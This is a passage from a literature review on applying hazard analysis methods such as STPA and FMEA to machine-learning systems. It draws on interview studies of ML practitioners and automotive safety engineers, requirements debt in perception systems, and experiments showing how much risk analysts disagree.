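| STPA: find unsafe control actions | The four categories are clear and lead to design choices | Teams would need to do this early in development |
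| STPA: look for causes | There was too little time to discuss this properly | Where should the search stop? |

A research scientist said it was very difficult to get people in ML to write down a model of an entire system, which is the second step of STPA. Another said that nobody knows whether some future harms are 10% or 90% likely, which would make the likelihood ratings in an FMEA guesswork. Participants also wondered how either method could work for a language model with no defined use.

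Some of these difficulties would be smaller for a pedestrian detector, because it has a defined use, the losses are obvious, and a team can measure how often it misses people. But its internal functions are no easier to separate, and its developers have no better way to know whether their list of failure modes is complete.

Participants had stronger doubts about companies than about the methods. A product manager called the two processes "so far from where our engineering culture is at" and thought companies would have to hire a new type of person and change what they reward. Participants expected STPA to be harder to introduce than the other process, because more teams would have to cooperate and fewer people knew anything like it. They wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before investing in it.

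These were first impressions, and nobody tried either method on a real product. Rismani and colleagues report that "many" or "some" participants held a view but give no numbers, so we can't tell how common each doubt was. The sample probably also makes ML teams look more receptive than they are, because someone whose job is to look for harms has more reason to welcome a structured method than a developer whose job is to improve recall.

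*From Silos to Systems* (2024) includes a longer collaboration on a topic closer to physical harm. Its lead author met monthly for eight months with two reinforcement-learning researchers, one of whom had developed algorithms for injecting insulin, where a wrong dose can be dangerous. The researchers only supplied information, and the lead author carried out the STPA. The project therefore shows that ML experts will support a hazard analysis, but not that they could do one themselves.

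### What engineering teams do in practice

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people for 30 minutes each about how their organisations or clients analyse hazards. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught AI software engineering. They included the safety lead of a large self-driving car company, so the group had more contact with physical risk than Rismani and colleagues' participants.

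Martelaro and colleagues approached 37 people through personal contacts and referrals, but only eight agreed to take part. They suspect that the subject put people off because talking about known risks can create legal liability. Two of the eight wanted to see the questions beforehand.

All eight practitioners thought it was important to consider hazards, but only one described a formal process that their company tracked. Formal methods were mostly confined to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, teams often skipped the work because it seemed slow and nobody required it. Some organisations also had a reason not to look for hazards, since knowing about one could make them culpable.

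Even teams that were willing to do hazard analysis struggled to fit it into the pace of development. One participant had developed a new method and tried to introduce it at a company, which appreciated the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said the work is never done, because by the time a review is finished the product has changed and the team has to start again. Teams tracked hazards in spreadsheets that had to be updated by hand. One company knew about specialised software but wouldn't pay for it.

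The interviews also suggest that the people analysing hazards often lack some of the relevant knowledge. One team left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that other engineers withheld details from the safety team, which they didn't consider technical enough. In small companies, data scientists may be the only technical staff working on AI, and they tend to think about the model and not the product around it. These gaps would be a particular problem in an STPA.

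A consultant described a client that had trouble training and supporting its staff in STPA. A teacher covered fault tree analysis in class but saw no evidence that students used it in their later work. These are two anecdotes from a very small sample, but they are a reason to doubt that a course alone would change practice.

### How developers interpret "AI safety"

Martelaro and colleagues recruited people whose work already related to hazards. Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied a more ordinary group, the downstream developers who build software around models that other people have trained. They interviewed 18 developers and analysed 16 of the interviews, because the other two yielded no useful answers. They also surveyed 86 developers and classified 874 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms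 and near-harms.

The interviewers first asked participants what they thought of AI safety. One participant talked about preventing answers that are offensive or break local laws. Another listed attacks on the model, stolen data, racist outputs, made-up statements and serious bugs in code copied from a language model. A third mentioned privacy and whether documents support the model's answers. Gao and colleagues found that participants consistently turned the broad term into specific engineering failures in their own products, so a later version of the paper uses "AI failures" instead of "AI safety".

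The interviewers contributed to this result. When participants moved on to indirect harms such as carbon emissions or superintelligent machines, the interviewers steered them back to technical failures. The opening answers are better evidence because they came before most of the steering.

Thinking about specific failures is useful because they are easier to test for than "safety". But a developer who thinks only about the failure may never ask where people will use the product, which matters because a made-up statement may be harmless in a story but dangerous in medical advice.

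| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey (1 to 5) | Share of the 874 incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable model | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |

An incident can belong to more than one category. Gao and colleagues conclude from such figures that developers pay too little attention to how people use their software. The survey supports this only weakly, because even the lowest score is high and 81% of respondents rated irresponsible use as very or extremely important. The database also isn't a fair measure of how often things go wrong, because outsiders notice a bad output more easily than a data leak.

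None of the 15 developer practices that Gao and colleagues identified is a hazard analysis. Of the 16 interviewees, 14 tested their models for failures, but only three tried to work out who would use the software and what might be sensitive for those users. In the survey, the least frequent practice was collecting feedback from users about failures, and 13% of respondents never did it.

Gaps in technical knowledge were a challenge for 86% of survey respondents, a shortage of staff for about 82%, unclear policies for 79% and a lack of money and time for 74%. These percentages probably overstate the problem, because respondents rated ready-made statements, and few people would deny that more staff would help. They also may not apply to carmakers, because only two of the interviewees and about 9% of the survey respondents described safety-critical systems.

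### Which obstacles training could remove

Open interviews give lower counts of obstacles, because people mention only the ones that come to mind. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different teams for *The Perils of Agency*. All of them worked on AI agents, which use a language model to plan tasks and carry them out with tools such as databases.

Each developer also completed a bow-tie analysis, a simple technique that safety engineers use. The analyst writes a risk in the middle of a diagram, then puts its causes and the measures against them on one side, and its consequences and the measures against those on the other. The developers did this during an interview of about an hour, so unfamiliar methods need not be a barrier if they are simple enough. But each developer analysed a risk their team had already tried to reduce, which is much easier than finding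 a new one.

| Obstacle | What the developers described | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | No specific guidance on the risks of agents | 9 |
| Knowledge | No good way to assess a risk | 10 |
| Time and pace | Pressure of time | 9 |
| Time and pace | Extra engineering work to build and maintain safeguards | 22 |
| Incentives | Other business priorities | 10 |
| Ownership | Risks in components that other teams built, or outside their own role | 15 |
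| Ownership | Other teams with different priorities | 6 |

The counts come from developers at a single company who already had experience dealing with risks. They cover all work to reduce product risks, not only hazard analysis. Still, the same four kinds of obstacle appear in the other interviews, and training would affect each differently.

Training can teach people what a hazard is and how to carry out an FMEA or STPA. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) estimates that someone already working in system safety could learn STPA within a few weeks. An ML developer would presumably need longer. But training can't teach what nobody knows, such as which images a pedestrian detector will get wrong. One of the IBM developers, who worked on a legal product, said there was almost no way to tell whether an answer was correct.

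A trained analyst works faster, and a language model could draft parts of the hazard analysis, as Hong and colleagues propose, but the product can still change before the analysis is finished. Analysing the product's function and operating conditions separately from the model would help more, because that part of the analysis can remain valid after the model is retrained. Teams could learn to do this through training, but managers would still have to schedule time for it.

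Training does little to change practitioners' incentives. Rismani and colleagues' participants said that companies reward research teams for publishing papers and product teams for launching products, so both can see risk work as a delay. Martelaro and colleagues heard of one company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had reported as possible later occurred. The bonus rewards people for speaking up, but pays nothing if the company prevents the failure. Regulation seems to be a stronger incentive, judging by where Martelaro and colleagues' participants had seen formal methods in use.

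For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. It had given its data scientists templates, training modules and personal coaching on responsible AI (RAI), the usual industry term for work on social and ethical risks. The data scientists had little reason to accept this help. They largely ignored the templates and treated client deadlines as more important. When asked about possible concerns, one immediately replied that "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". This was one organisation, and the training did not cover hazard analysis, but a lack of instruction was clearly not the main problem.

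**Ownership.** A product manager told Rismani and colleagues that it was unclear whether researchers or product managers should check that a test data set was representative. The people who assess a component may also have no power to change it. One IBM developer depended on another team's tool, and that team did not consider a vulnerability in it a priority. Training in STPA could help people notice such gaps, but only management can close them, by giving someone responsibility for the whole system and the authority to act. The same obstacle exists outside office software. Uber's test-vehicle group had no dedicated safety manager at the time of the Tempe crash.

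### Has anyone measured the effect of training?

No published study appears to have taught ML teams hazard analysis and then measured whether they found more hazards or built safer products. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* sensibly recommends that AI companies without a structured method try STPA on a narrow problem, then weigh the costs and benefits before adopting it more widely.

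In the closest experiment, Nahar and colleagues tested a way to get developers interested. They recruited 29 practitioners, most with no particular commitment to responsible AI, and asked them to look for possible harms in their own ML projects. Everyone did one task without help. For a second, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to read either two plain stories about harm or two vivid ones, which a language model had written about the participant's own project. In one vivid story, a maintenance system neglects a lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the disabled employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

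| Average per participant | Plain stories | Vivid stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on the first task, without stories | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on the second task | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms found in the first task | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms found in the second task | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in the second task | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who read the vivid stories spent twice as long on the second task as those who read the plain ones, and found one more harm on average. The paper's introduction mentions "10 times more" time, which seems to refer to the increase from the first task to the second. Some of the extra harms may have come directly from the stories. The researchers counted harms but did not establish which were serious or likely, and they don't know whether the effect lasts.

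The experiment concerned fairness, but it is relevant to training because the participants found more harms without learning a hazard analysis method or any other new technique. They had missed harms at least partly because they saw no reason to look for them. For a team that builds pedestrian detectors, the NTSB's factual account of the Tempe crash might have the same effect as a vivid story.

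## What engineers in safety-critical industry say about machine learning

ISO 26262 already requires carmakers to analyze physical hazards, but they have difficulty making the analysis, and the requirements that follow from it, work for a component trained on data. Henriksson and colleagues asked only two safety experts about this. Larger studies of people in the industry included few safety engineers, so it matters which participants made each statement.

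### What the safety specialists said

For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Eight came from five companies, including a carmaker and an automated driving firm, and two were academics who had worked with ML in industry. The researchers identified 17 difficulties in writing requirements for training data and for the monitors that check a model during operation.

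Two of the ten specialised in safety: a functional safety manager for sensor systems and an academic who studies the functional safety of driver assistance. The paper labels each quotation with its speaker, so readers can tell which remarks are theirs.

The safety manager raised a problem with using a monitor. If the monitor is responsible for safety, engineers may develop it to an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) and leave the model at QM, the class for ordinary quality control. They must then show "freedom from interference", meaning that a fault in the less critical model can't disrupt the monitor, for example by overwriting its memory. Someone who thought only about the model's accuracy would probably miss this requirement.

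The manager also wanted to know in which context the team could use its training data. The academic asked whether a good measure of variety in data exists.

A developer who also tested automated driving functions wanted to know which confidence score would ensure a correct classification. The safety manager agreed that confidence was important but asked, "what can actually go wrong here?" Two remarks can't show how two professions think, but these are consistent with developers measuring a model's errors and safety managers asking what those errors could cause.

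Only four of the 15 quotations in the paper's results come from the safety specialists, while seven come from that one developer. Even this study, which had the best access to safety specialists, mostly reports developers' views.

*Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, by Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies, held between December 2021 and April 2022. The participants included one compliance officer and one system safety engineer, who was interviewed alone. The researchers gave each participant a random number to protect their identity, so readers cannot tell which remarks are the safety engineer's.

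One participant, who evidently works on safety, said their company carries out a hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, derives safety requirements from it and makes them a condition of the supplier's contract. They had never seen a study showing that satellite positioning or map data met an integrity level, and said choosing a supplier for these took "a leap of faith". Satellite positioning doesn't depend on a trained model, so the difficulty of getting safety evidence from suppliers is not specific to ML.

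### What developers, architects and requirements engineers said

Seventeen of the 19 participants in Habibullah and colleagues' study talked about breaking requirements down into smaller ones. One said this gets difficult because an engineer can work out from the car's function roughly how accurate the perception software has to be, but not how precisely people must draw the boxes in the training images, which depends on how the software works. The developers have to translate the accuracy requirement into a requirement for the boxes, and the participant said things easily get lost in so many translations.

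Another participant thought it impossible to capture an autonomous vehicle's behaviour in requirements. Their team starts with a rough set and learns from road tests exactly how the car should behave. This is a sensible way to discover requirements, but it weakens the tests as evidence. The team needs a new test to check any requirement that came from an earlier one.

Data requirements caused similar trouble. Six of the ten people whom Heyn and colleagues interviewed said they lacked requirements for the variety of the data or criteria for its completeness. The developer of automated driving functions asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow. Another developer had been told to collect data under "varying weather conditions" and wondered what that meant. Gauerhof and colleagues were similarly unspecific when they asked for a "sufficient" range of data, but these developers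 had to decide for themselves what data to collect.

Five of the ten found that the safety standards their companies used gave no suitable guidance for developing models. A principal engineer complained that ISO 26262 sets failure rates for hardware but prescribes only a process for software. A requirements engineer said the standard doesn't cover whether the data are representative. In the group interviews, a participant objected that ISO 26262 requires a product to always be correct, although even classical electronics don't behave in such a yes-or-no way. Another said engineers who aren't experts in functional safety struggle to understand what the standard means for their daily work.

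Four of Heyn and colleagues' interviewees could see only a model's inputs and outputs. The usual explanation is that nobody can read millions of parameters, but the developer of automated driving functions gave another reason: "we have a supplier and they don't want to tell us". The fault model is therefore missing partly because contracts let suppliers withhold information. The researchers recommend avoiding such restrictions. Access to the parameters alone would probably not help a carmaker much, but a supplier could also disclose which conditions its data covered and where the model did badly in tests.

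Developers had reservations about monitors as well. One said that safety had moved from the model to the monitor, when it should come from both together. Another pointed out that a car has little computing power to spare for a monitor, and that checking each detection a second time lowers the share of real objects the system recognises.

### Workshops and a survey from 2017

Some of these complaints date from soon after carmakers began using deep learning. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reported on six workshops with partners from the Swedish vehicle industry, including Volvo's car and truck companies. Markus Borg later led the work on SMIRK.

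Workshop participants had trouble with the word "robustness" because it has a technical definition, but they tended to use it to mean "something you can trust". To give them a shared example, the researchers used a detector that only reports whether an animal is in the picture. Participants could then agree that, when the light is poor or the sun is shining into the camera, a robust detector should neither miss animals nor cause braking for animals that aren't there. They did not settle how many mistakes would be acceptable.

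The participants also raised four questions about ISO 26262:

- **Is a neural network a single software unit or a larger component?** The answer determines which parts of the standard apply to it.
- **Can engineers treat wrong classifications like hardware failures, with a target rate?** Pai's derivation for signs at an airport treats them much like this.
- **What does complete test coverage mean for a neural network?** There is still no agreed measure.
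- **Which measures of accuracy belong in the requirements?** Paterson and colleagues still listed the choice of metrics as an open question in 2025.

The researchers then surveyed 49 practitioners in safety-critical industries in July and August 2017. Twenty worked mainly in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. Seventeen were system architects, ten were product developers and seven were managers. The survey was open to safety engineers, but the paper doesn't report how many took part. Eight respondents knew nothing about ML, 25 had a basic awareness of it, and 16 could build an ML solution alone or with guidance. None considered themselves an expert.

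Twenty-nine of the 49 respondents expected ML to be important in their organisation's safety-critical products, and the same number said their organisation found ML particularly difficult to verify and validate. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared. When Borg and colleagues asked about possible solutions, they rated simulated tests as the most promising and probabilistic methods as the least. The low rating of probabilistic methods is awkward for anyone who wants to base safety cases on measured error rates, as Werling and colleagues do, though opinions may have changed since 2017.

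Respondents who rated their ML skills more highly tended to give more importance to the difficulty of seeing inside a model (a rank correlation of 0.61, where 1 means the rankings match exactly) and to the enormous number of possible inputs (0.54). Borg and colleagues suggest that these two problems are hard for non-experts to understand. Another explanation is that people who work with ML attach more importance to everything about it, since they also rated ML as more important to their organisation. Either way, a company that asked only its engineers with the least ML experience might get a different ranking of concerns.

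### Requirements debt

The newest interviews concern what happens to requirements after a team has written them. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers for about an hour each between March and June 2025. The practitioners included architects, software engineers, an ML engineer, an engineering manager and a chief executive, but none had safety in their job title. The paper refers to 13 companies, but its list of interviewees names only 11, because two companies appear twice.

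Programmers use the term "technical debt" for work that a team puts off in order to finish sooner and that costs more to do later. Requirements debt is the version that builds up when requirements become incomplete, ambiguous, inconsistent or out of date. Saeeda and Abraham argue that ML makes this much more likely, because a team can retrain a model faster than it can revise the documents that describe it. They see the debt as a by-product of this difference in speed, so careful people can accumulate it too. These four forms matter most for safety:

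| Form of debt | What falls behind |
|---|---|
| Semantic drift | The written requirements no longer describe what the model does |
| Validation backlog | Updates arrive faster than testers can check the new behaviour |
| Calibration debt | A sensor changes, but the team puts off adjusting the software that combines the sensors' data |
| Safety assurance lag | Hazards, risk ratings and safety evidence describe an earlier version |

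The interviewees also described two different rules for judging an update. An ML engineer said that a model may get worse at something if a more important improvement elsewhere justifies it. A solution architect said that engineers calculate the accuracy for every scenario and take the worst. In an invented example, retraining raises a detector's recall from 98% to 99.5% in daylight but lowers it from 95% to 92% at dusk. The ML engineer's rule could allow the release, since most driving happens in daylight. The detector has become worse by the architect's rule, because its lowest recall has fallen from 95% to 92%. A safety engineer would want to know how many dangerous encounters happen at dusk before accepting either answer.

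The idea of requirements debt is more convincing than the evidence for it. Interviewees described changing requirements, missing documents and postponed checks, and the researchers sorted these into kinds of debt. Some quotations don't fit the conclusions well. To support safety assurance lag, the researchers quote a software engineer who said that risk analysis scores change as tools and methods change, which concerns changes in the analysis, not the model. To support the claim that old test results lose their validity, they quote a chief executive who said that computing will move to quantum machines.

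No printed quotation describes a specific release in which a team relied on outdated hazard evidence. The interviews therefore make the problem plausible but don't show how common it is. Nouri and colleagues found that companies save up changes before analysing them, which offers some support.

### From a model update to outdated hazard evidence

Saeeda and Abraham describe the effects of changing a model in different parts of their paper. When developers retrain a model or change its design, it behaves in new ways, but the written requirements stay the same. Testers therefore have no criteria for the new behaviour and keep checking the old. The risk assessment also still refers to the old behaviour, so the safety evidence built on it goes out of date.

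Their account is general, so an invented example may help. A car's emergency braking system reacts to pedestrians in the car's path. The developers replace its model with one that also predicts where people are about to walk, so the car now brakes for someone who seems likely to step into the road. This should save lives because the car can brake earlier, but it will also sometimes brake hard for a person who was only waiting at the kerb.

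| Document | What it assumes | What happens after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The car brakes for a pedestrian in its path | The car also brakes for a pedestrian who may enter its path |
| Acceptance test | A false alarm is a detection with nobody there | Somebody is there, so the test counts no false alarm |
| Hazard analysis | Needless braking happens when the detector reports an imaginary person | Needless braking can happen beside any busy bus stop |
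| Safety case | The low false-alarm rate shows that needless braking is rare | The false-alarm rate leaves out the new main cause |

The team had identified the hazard, needless braking with another car close behind, and had evidence that it was under control. That evidence is still true, since the detector rarely reports people who aren't there, but it no longer shows that the hazard is under control. The false-alarm rate might even improve with the new model, so a team that reopened the hazard analysis only when a metric got worse would not reopen it.

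Unlike ordinary retraining, this update changes the car's function, but the developers may see only a better model for the same task. The safety engineer would recognise the problem at once but may not hear about the update. Even if someone asks for a new analysis, it may be out of date when it is finished. For example, if the analysis takes two months and the team releases a new model every month, it will describe a model two versions old.

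Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of checks still to be done and revising the safety case with each retraining. The register works only for checks that somebody knows are necessary. In the invented case, the team could also have made a test of the assumption behind the hazard analysis by driving past people standing still at the kerb and checking that the car doesn't brake. The new model would have failed, and someone would then have gone back to the hazard analysis.

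### Driving systems that learn in service

The gap between the model and its documents would be harder to manage if a car changed its own driving functions while in use. Leading regulators and industry experts from several parts of the world, interviewed in depth about such systems, strongly supported allowing these changes within boundaries approved in advance, but disagreed about whether a person should have to oversee them. They also wanted developers to produce a safety case and operators to maintain a safety management plan for as long as the system is in use. They thought regulators could introduce all this without replacing their existing frameworks.

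The experts thought regulators may struggle to build up and keep enough knowledge and staff. They also thought the boundaries are hard to describe well enough to approve, which is the requirements problem again. A regulator could easily let a car adjust its following distance between two fixed limits. It is much harder to enforce a rule that the car may improve its recognition of pedestrians as long as it gets no worse for any group of them, because checking this would mean testing every group after every change.

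### Safety problems and teamwork problems

Some of these difficulties have little to do with safety. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) is based on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations that build ordinary software with ML components. Twenty-three had ML-focused jobs and nine were mainly software engineers, and the paper's list of roles has no category for safety.

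Collaboration was hardest at three points: agreeing on requirements and dividing them up, negotiating the quality and amount of training data, and joining the ML work to the rest of the product. The vehicle engineers complained about all three. In one organisation, a small team developed a quality-control product while four data scientists at another company built its model. The two groups were distant, like a carmaker and its supplier. Their relationship was formal, and the product team had the power in negotiations.

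For comparison, Azamnouri, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration and Communication Challenges in ML Engineering Teams*, interviewed 12 practitioners at a global chip-equipment company and identified 16 difficulties. People mentioned unclear roles most often. Seven of the 12 mentioned poor communication early in a project, and six mentioned colleagues who knew too little about ML. One integration task seemed to need 100 hours, but the people involved finished it in about two hours once they talked to each other directly.

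The same company had a dispute about what counts as an error. A defect-detection model marked more areas than human inspectors did, and some colleagues concluded that the model was worse. Whether they were right depends on whether the extra areas were defective. Safety engineers and ML developers have similar arguments about detections, so this kind of dispute isn't limited to safety-critical work.

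A rough way to separate the two kinds of difficulty is to ask which would remain if the product could not hurt anybody.

| Difficulty | Reported in the vehicle studies | Reported in the other two studies | Would remain in a harmless product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague requirements for models or data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unclear responsibilities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Missing or outdated documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
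| Safety standards that set no error rate for software | Yes | No | No |
| Keeping an unrated model from disturbing a safety monitor | Yes | No | No |
| Hazard evidence that describes an old version | Yes | No | No |

The "No" entries in the third column may partly reflect who was interviewed. At the semiconductor company, development engineers carry out FMEA, but none of the 12 interviewees had that job title.

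The problem in the last row, outdated documents, occurs in every kind of software project, and a team can usually tolerate it. For a car, though, the decision to release the product depends on the safety case, so an outdated page in it can hide a hazard from the people who approve the release.

*Towards Effective Collaboration between Software Engineers and Data Scientists* (Busquim and Lima, 2024) reports that clear responsibilities and concise documents can improve communication, based on focus groups with seven data scientists and software engineers. These measures take little effort and would help a vehicle team too. In an early conversation, the safety engineer could learn that the brake now reacts to predictions, but no one would learn which predictions will be wrong or how many wrong ones are acceptable.

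### Three safety specialists among 45 interviewees

The vehicle studies agree on a good deal, but the agreement is less impressive than the number of studies suggests.

| Study | Participants | Safety specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Heyn and colleagues | 10 | 2 |
| Habibullah and colleagues | 19 | 1, and a compliance officer |
| Saeeda and Abraham | 16 | 0 |
| Borg and colleagues (survey) | 49 | Not reported |

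The three interview studies cover 45 people if each participant is counted once, and only three of them specialised in safety. Others may have worked on safety under another title, as architects and requirements engineers in the car industry often must. Still, the studies mainly record how people who build perception systems experience safety work, and contain little about what safety engineers think of the models they receive.

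The samples also come from a small, connected community. Researchers in Gothenburg led all three interview studies, and Hans-Martin Heyn and Eric Knauss worked on two of them. Markus Borg was an author of both the perception study and the survey. The perception study had authors from Zenseact, which develops driving software, and Kognic, which labels data. Both companies also supplied interviewees for the study of requirements debt. People who share employers, suppliers and conferences tend to describe their problems in similar terms. Engineers in China or the United States, where companies have put many self-driving cars on the road, may have different problems.

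Interviews also can't uncover hazards that nobody has noticed, however many engineers take part. An engineer can report a missing guideline or an outdated document, but SMIRK's developers couldn't have reported their detector's weakness at the edge of the frame before they measured it. The studies therefore can't show whether teams with vague data requirements overlook more hazards than other teams.

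Company records could provide better evidence. A researcher could compare the date of each model release with the date of the last change to the hazard analysis, then check whether later incidents involved hazards missing from that analysis. Getting access would be difficult. Habibullah and colleagues could not publish their interview transcripts, or even details of how the companies work, because the information was too sensitive.

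## How far a risk analysis depends on who carries it out

The interviews show what people in each profession think of hazard analysis, but they can't show whether a safety engineer and an ML developer would find different hazards in the same product. A cognition gap is the difference in what people from different disciplines notice, call a failure and judge likely when they analyse the same system. The term is not settled, and other writers may use it differently.

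### Telling a cognition gap from other differences

Two safety engineers will also disagree with each other, so discipline matters only if people from different disciplines disagree more than colleagues do. For the hazards people notice, the gap is

G = O_same − O_different

Here O is the overlap between two people's hazard lists, which is the number of hazards on both lists divided by the number of distinct hazards across the two. O_same is the average overlap for pairs from the same discipline, and O_different is the average for pairs from different disciplines. If G, the difference between these averages, is zero, a person's discipline makes no difference to the overlap. The same comparison works for what people call a failure and how likely they think it is, using agreement on labels or ratings instead of overlap.

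Even a large G could have a simpler cause:

- **Vocabulary.** To an ML developer, a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian can be a false positive, while a safety engineer may use the term only for needless braking. The disagreement should disappear once both describe the event in plain words.
- **Knowledge.** The safety engineer may not know that the detector has a confidence threshold, and the developer may not know how long the car takes to stop. The disagreement should shrink once both have the same facts about the system.
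- **Incentives.** A developer close to a deadline may think of a hazard and leave it out. The disagreement should shrink if the lists are anonymous or if someone pays for each valid hazard.

A cognition gap is whatever remains after all three. It is hard to separate from knowledge, because a discipline is partly a body of knowledge. An hour's briefing can convey the facts about one detector, but not what an engineer has learned from ten years of reading accident reports. It seems reasonable to count facts about the product as knowledge, and habits from training and experience as part of the gap.

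### Two hospital teams, one process

Risk analysts disagreed with one another long before ML was used in cars. The clearest case comes from a hospital trust in England, where Shebl (2010), in *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, had two teams separately analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Wrong doses of these drugs can damage a patient's kidneys or hearing. Each team included doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Both teams received the same start and end points for the process and followed the same rules, and the people leading the sessions stayed out of the discussion.

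The teams described the process in much the same way, but agreed on little else.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 50 | 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Range of risk priority numbers | 12 to 168 | 32 to 576 | |
| Failures scoring 168 or more | 3 | 34 | |

Shebl reports a 17% overlap between the two lists of 50 failures, counting 17 shared failures out of 100 entries. If each shared failure is counted only once, there are 83 distinct failures and the overlap is 20%. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a very rough total of 50 × 50 / 17, or 147 failures, so about 64 would be on neither list.

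The scores differed even for the 17 failures that both teams had found. Team 2's risk priority numbers for these added up to 4,518 and Team 1's to 1,165. Each number is the product of three scores, so a team that scores about 1.6 times higher on each scale ends up with a total nearly four times as high. The teams also disagreed on what to fix first, which they need not have done if Team 2 had merely been stricter throughout. No failure appeared in both teams' top five. Team 1 gave its highest scores to prescribing and monitoring problems, such as unclear changes on the drug chart. Team 2 was more worried about nurses giving the drug at the wrong time or rate.

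The team members' professions may have affected the results. Team 1 included a laboratory manager and treated laboratory analysis as a separate step. Team 2 had four pharmacists, compared with two in Team 1, and included two pharmacy reviews in its analysis. Shebl suggests that the make-up of the teams may have influenced which failures they found. However, two teams are too few to separate the effect of profession from that of the individual members.

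Both teams also missed a common hazard, although their members were experienced and were analysing work they did every day. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that staff had reported over three years. Seven were omitted doses, the most frequent type, and two concerned a prescription for the wrong route into the body. Neither team had listed either failure. The teams expected most of the failures they listed to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Staff don't report everything, so the true frequency could be closer to the teams' estimate.

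### Disagreement over integrity levels

In the hospital study, the teams had to find the failures before scoring them, but car engineers disagree even when they are given the hazard. In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) asked 12 practitioners to rate two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h. Eight were functional safety specialists and four were development or systems engineers who applied functional safety in their work. They worked in three groups of four and changed groups twice. Before the third round, the researchers gave them written rules for rating severity and controllability, based on factors such as speed and time to collision.

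| Round | Pod hits a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes for no reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. First groups | ASIL A, B and C | QM, ASIL A and B |
| 2. New groups | QM, ASIL C and C | QM, ASIL A and A |
| 3. Same groups, with rules | three different ratings | three different ratings |
| 4. New groups, with rules | groups still differed | ASIL A from all three |

In the second round, one group thought that a pod running into a pedestrian needed only ordinary quality control, while the other two asked for the second-strictest safety level. All three had rated the severity S3, so they must have disagreed about exposure or controllability. The researchers had written no rules for rating exposure because they thought it would almost certainly be E4, but for this event the exposure ratings varied more than those for severity or controllability.

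The groups also agreed less in the last round than their matching ASILs suggest. Two groups rated the severity of needless braking S1 and the third rated it S2, so to reach the same ASIL they must also have disagreed about exposure or controllability. A safety manager who compared only the final ASILs would miss these disagreements.

The groups attributed the variation to differences in experience, training and culture, though inexperience is a poor explanation because eight of the 12 participants had taken part in discussions of the international ISO 26262 committee. Khastgir and colleagues add that a lower ASIL makes development cheaper, which can bias the ratings. The workshop results are for whole groups, so they can't show whether safety specialists and development engineers rate differently. Two events and 12 people are also a small basis for any claim about the car industry.

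Security experts show the same pattern. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis* (2013), 39 experts ranked ways of attacking a system from 1 (easiest) to 10 (hardest). They broadly agreed that one attack was easy, but their rankings of it ranged from 1 to 10, so a company that asked only one expert could have been told it was the easiest or the hardest.

In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60% of cases and came within one level of each other in 96.7%. Two people choosing scores at random would be within one level 62.5% of the time, so the second figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears. Most of the disagreements concerned controls that the documents described but the assessors could not inspect directly.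 The assessors disagreed about what counts as evidence, as a safety engineer and an ML developer might when they read a test report.

### How much the method matters

A better method might reduce this variation between analysts. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared fault tree analysis, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven and trained each group for two hours in each method. Each group then used every method once to find software safety requirements, each time for a different system: train doors, antilock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system.

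| Method | Share of the requirements found | Share of the types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The STPA sessions produced the most requirements and took the longest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured efficiency only by time, so they call the other two methods more efficient. Per minute, however, the STPA sessions produced slightly more requirements than the FMEA sessions.

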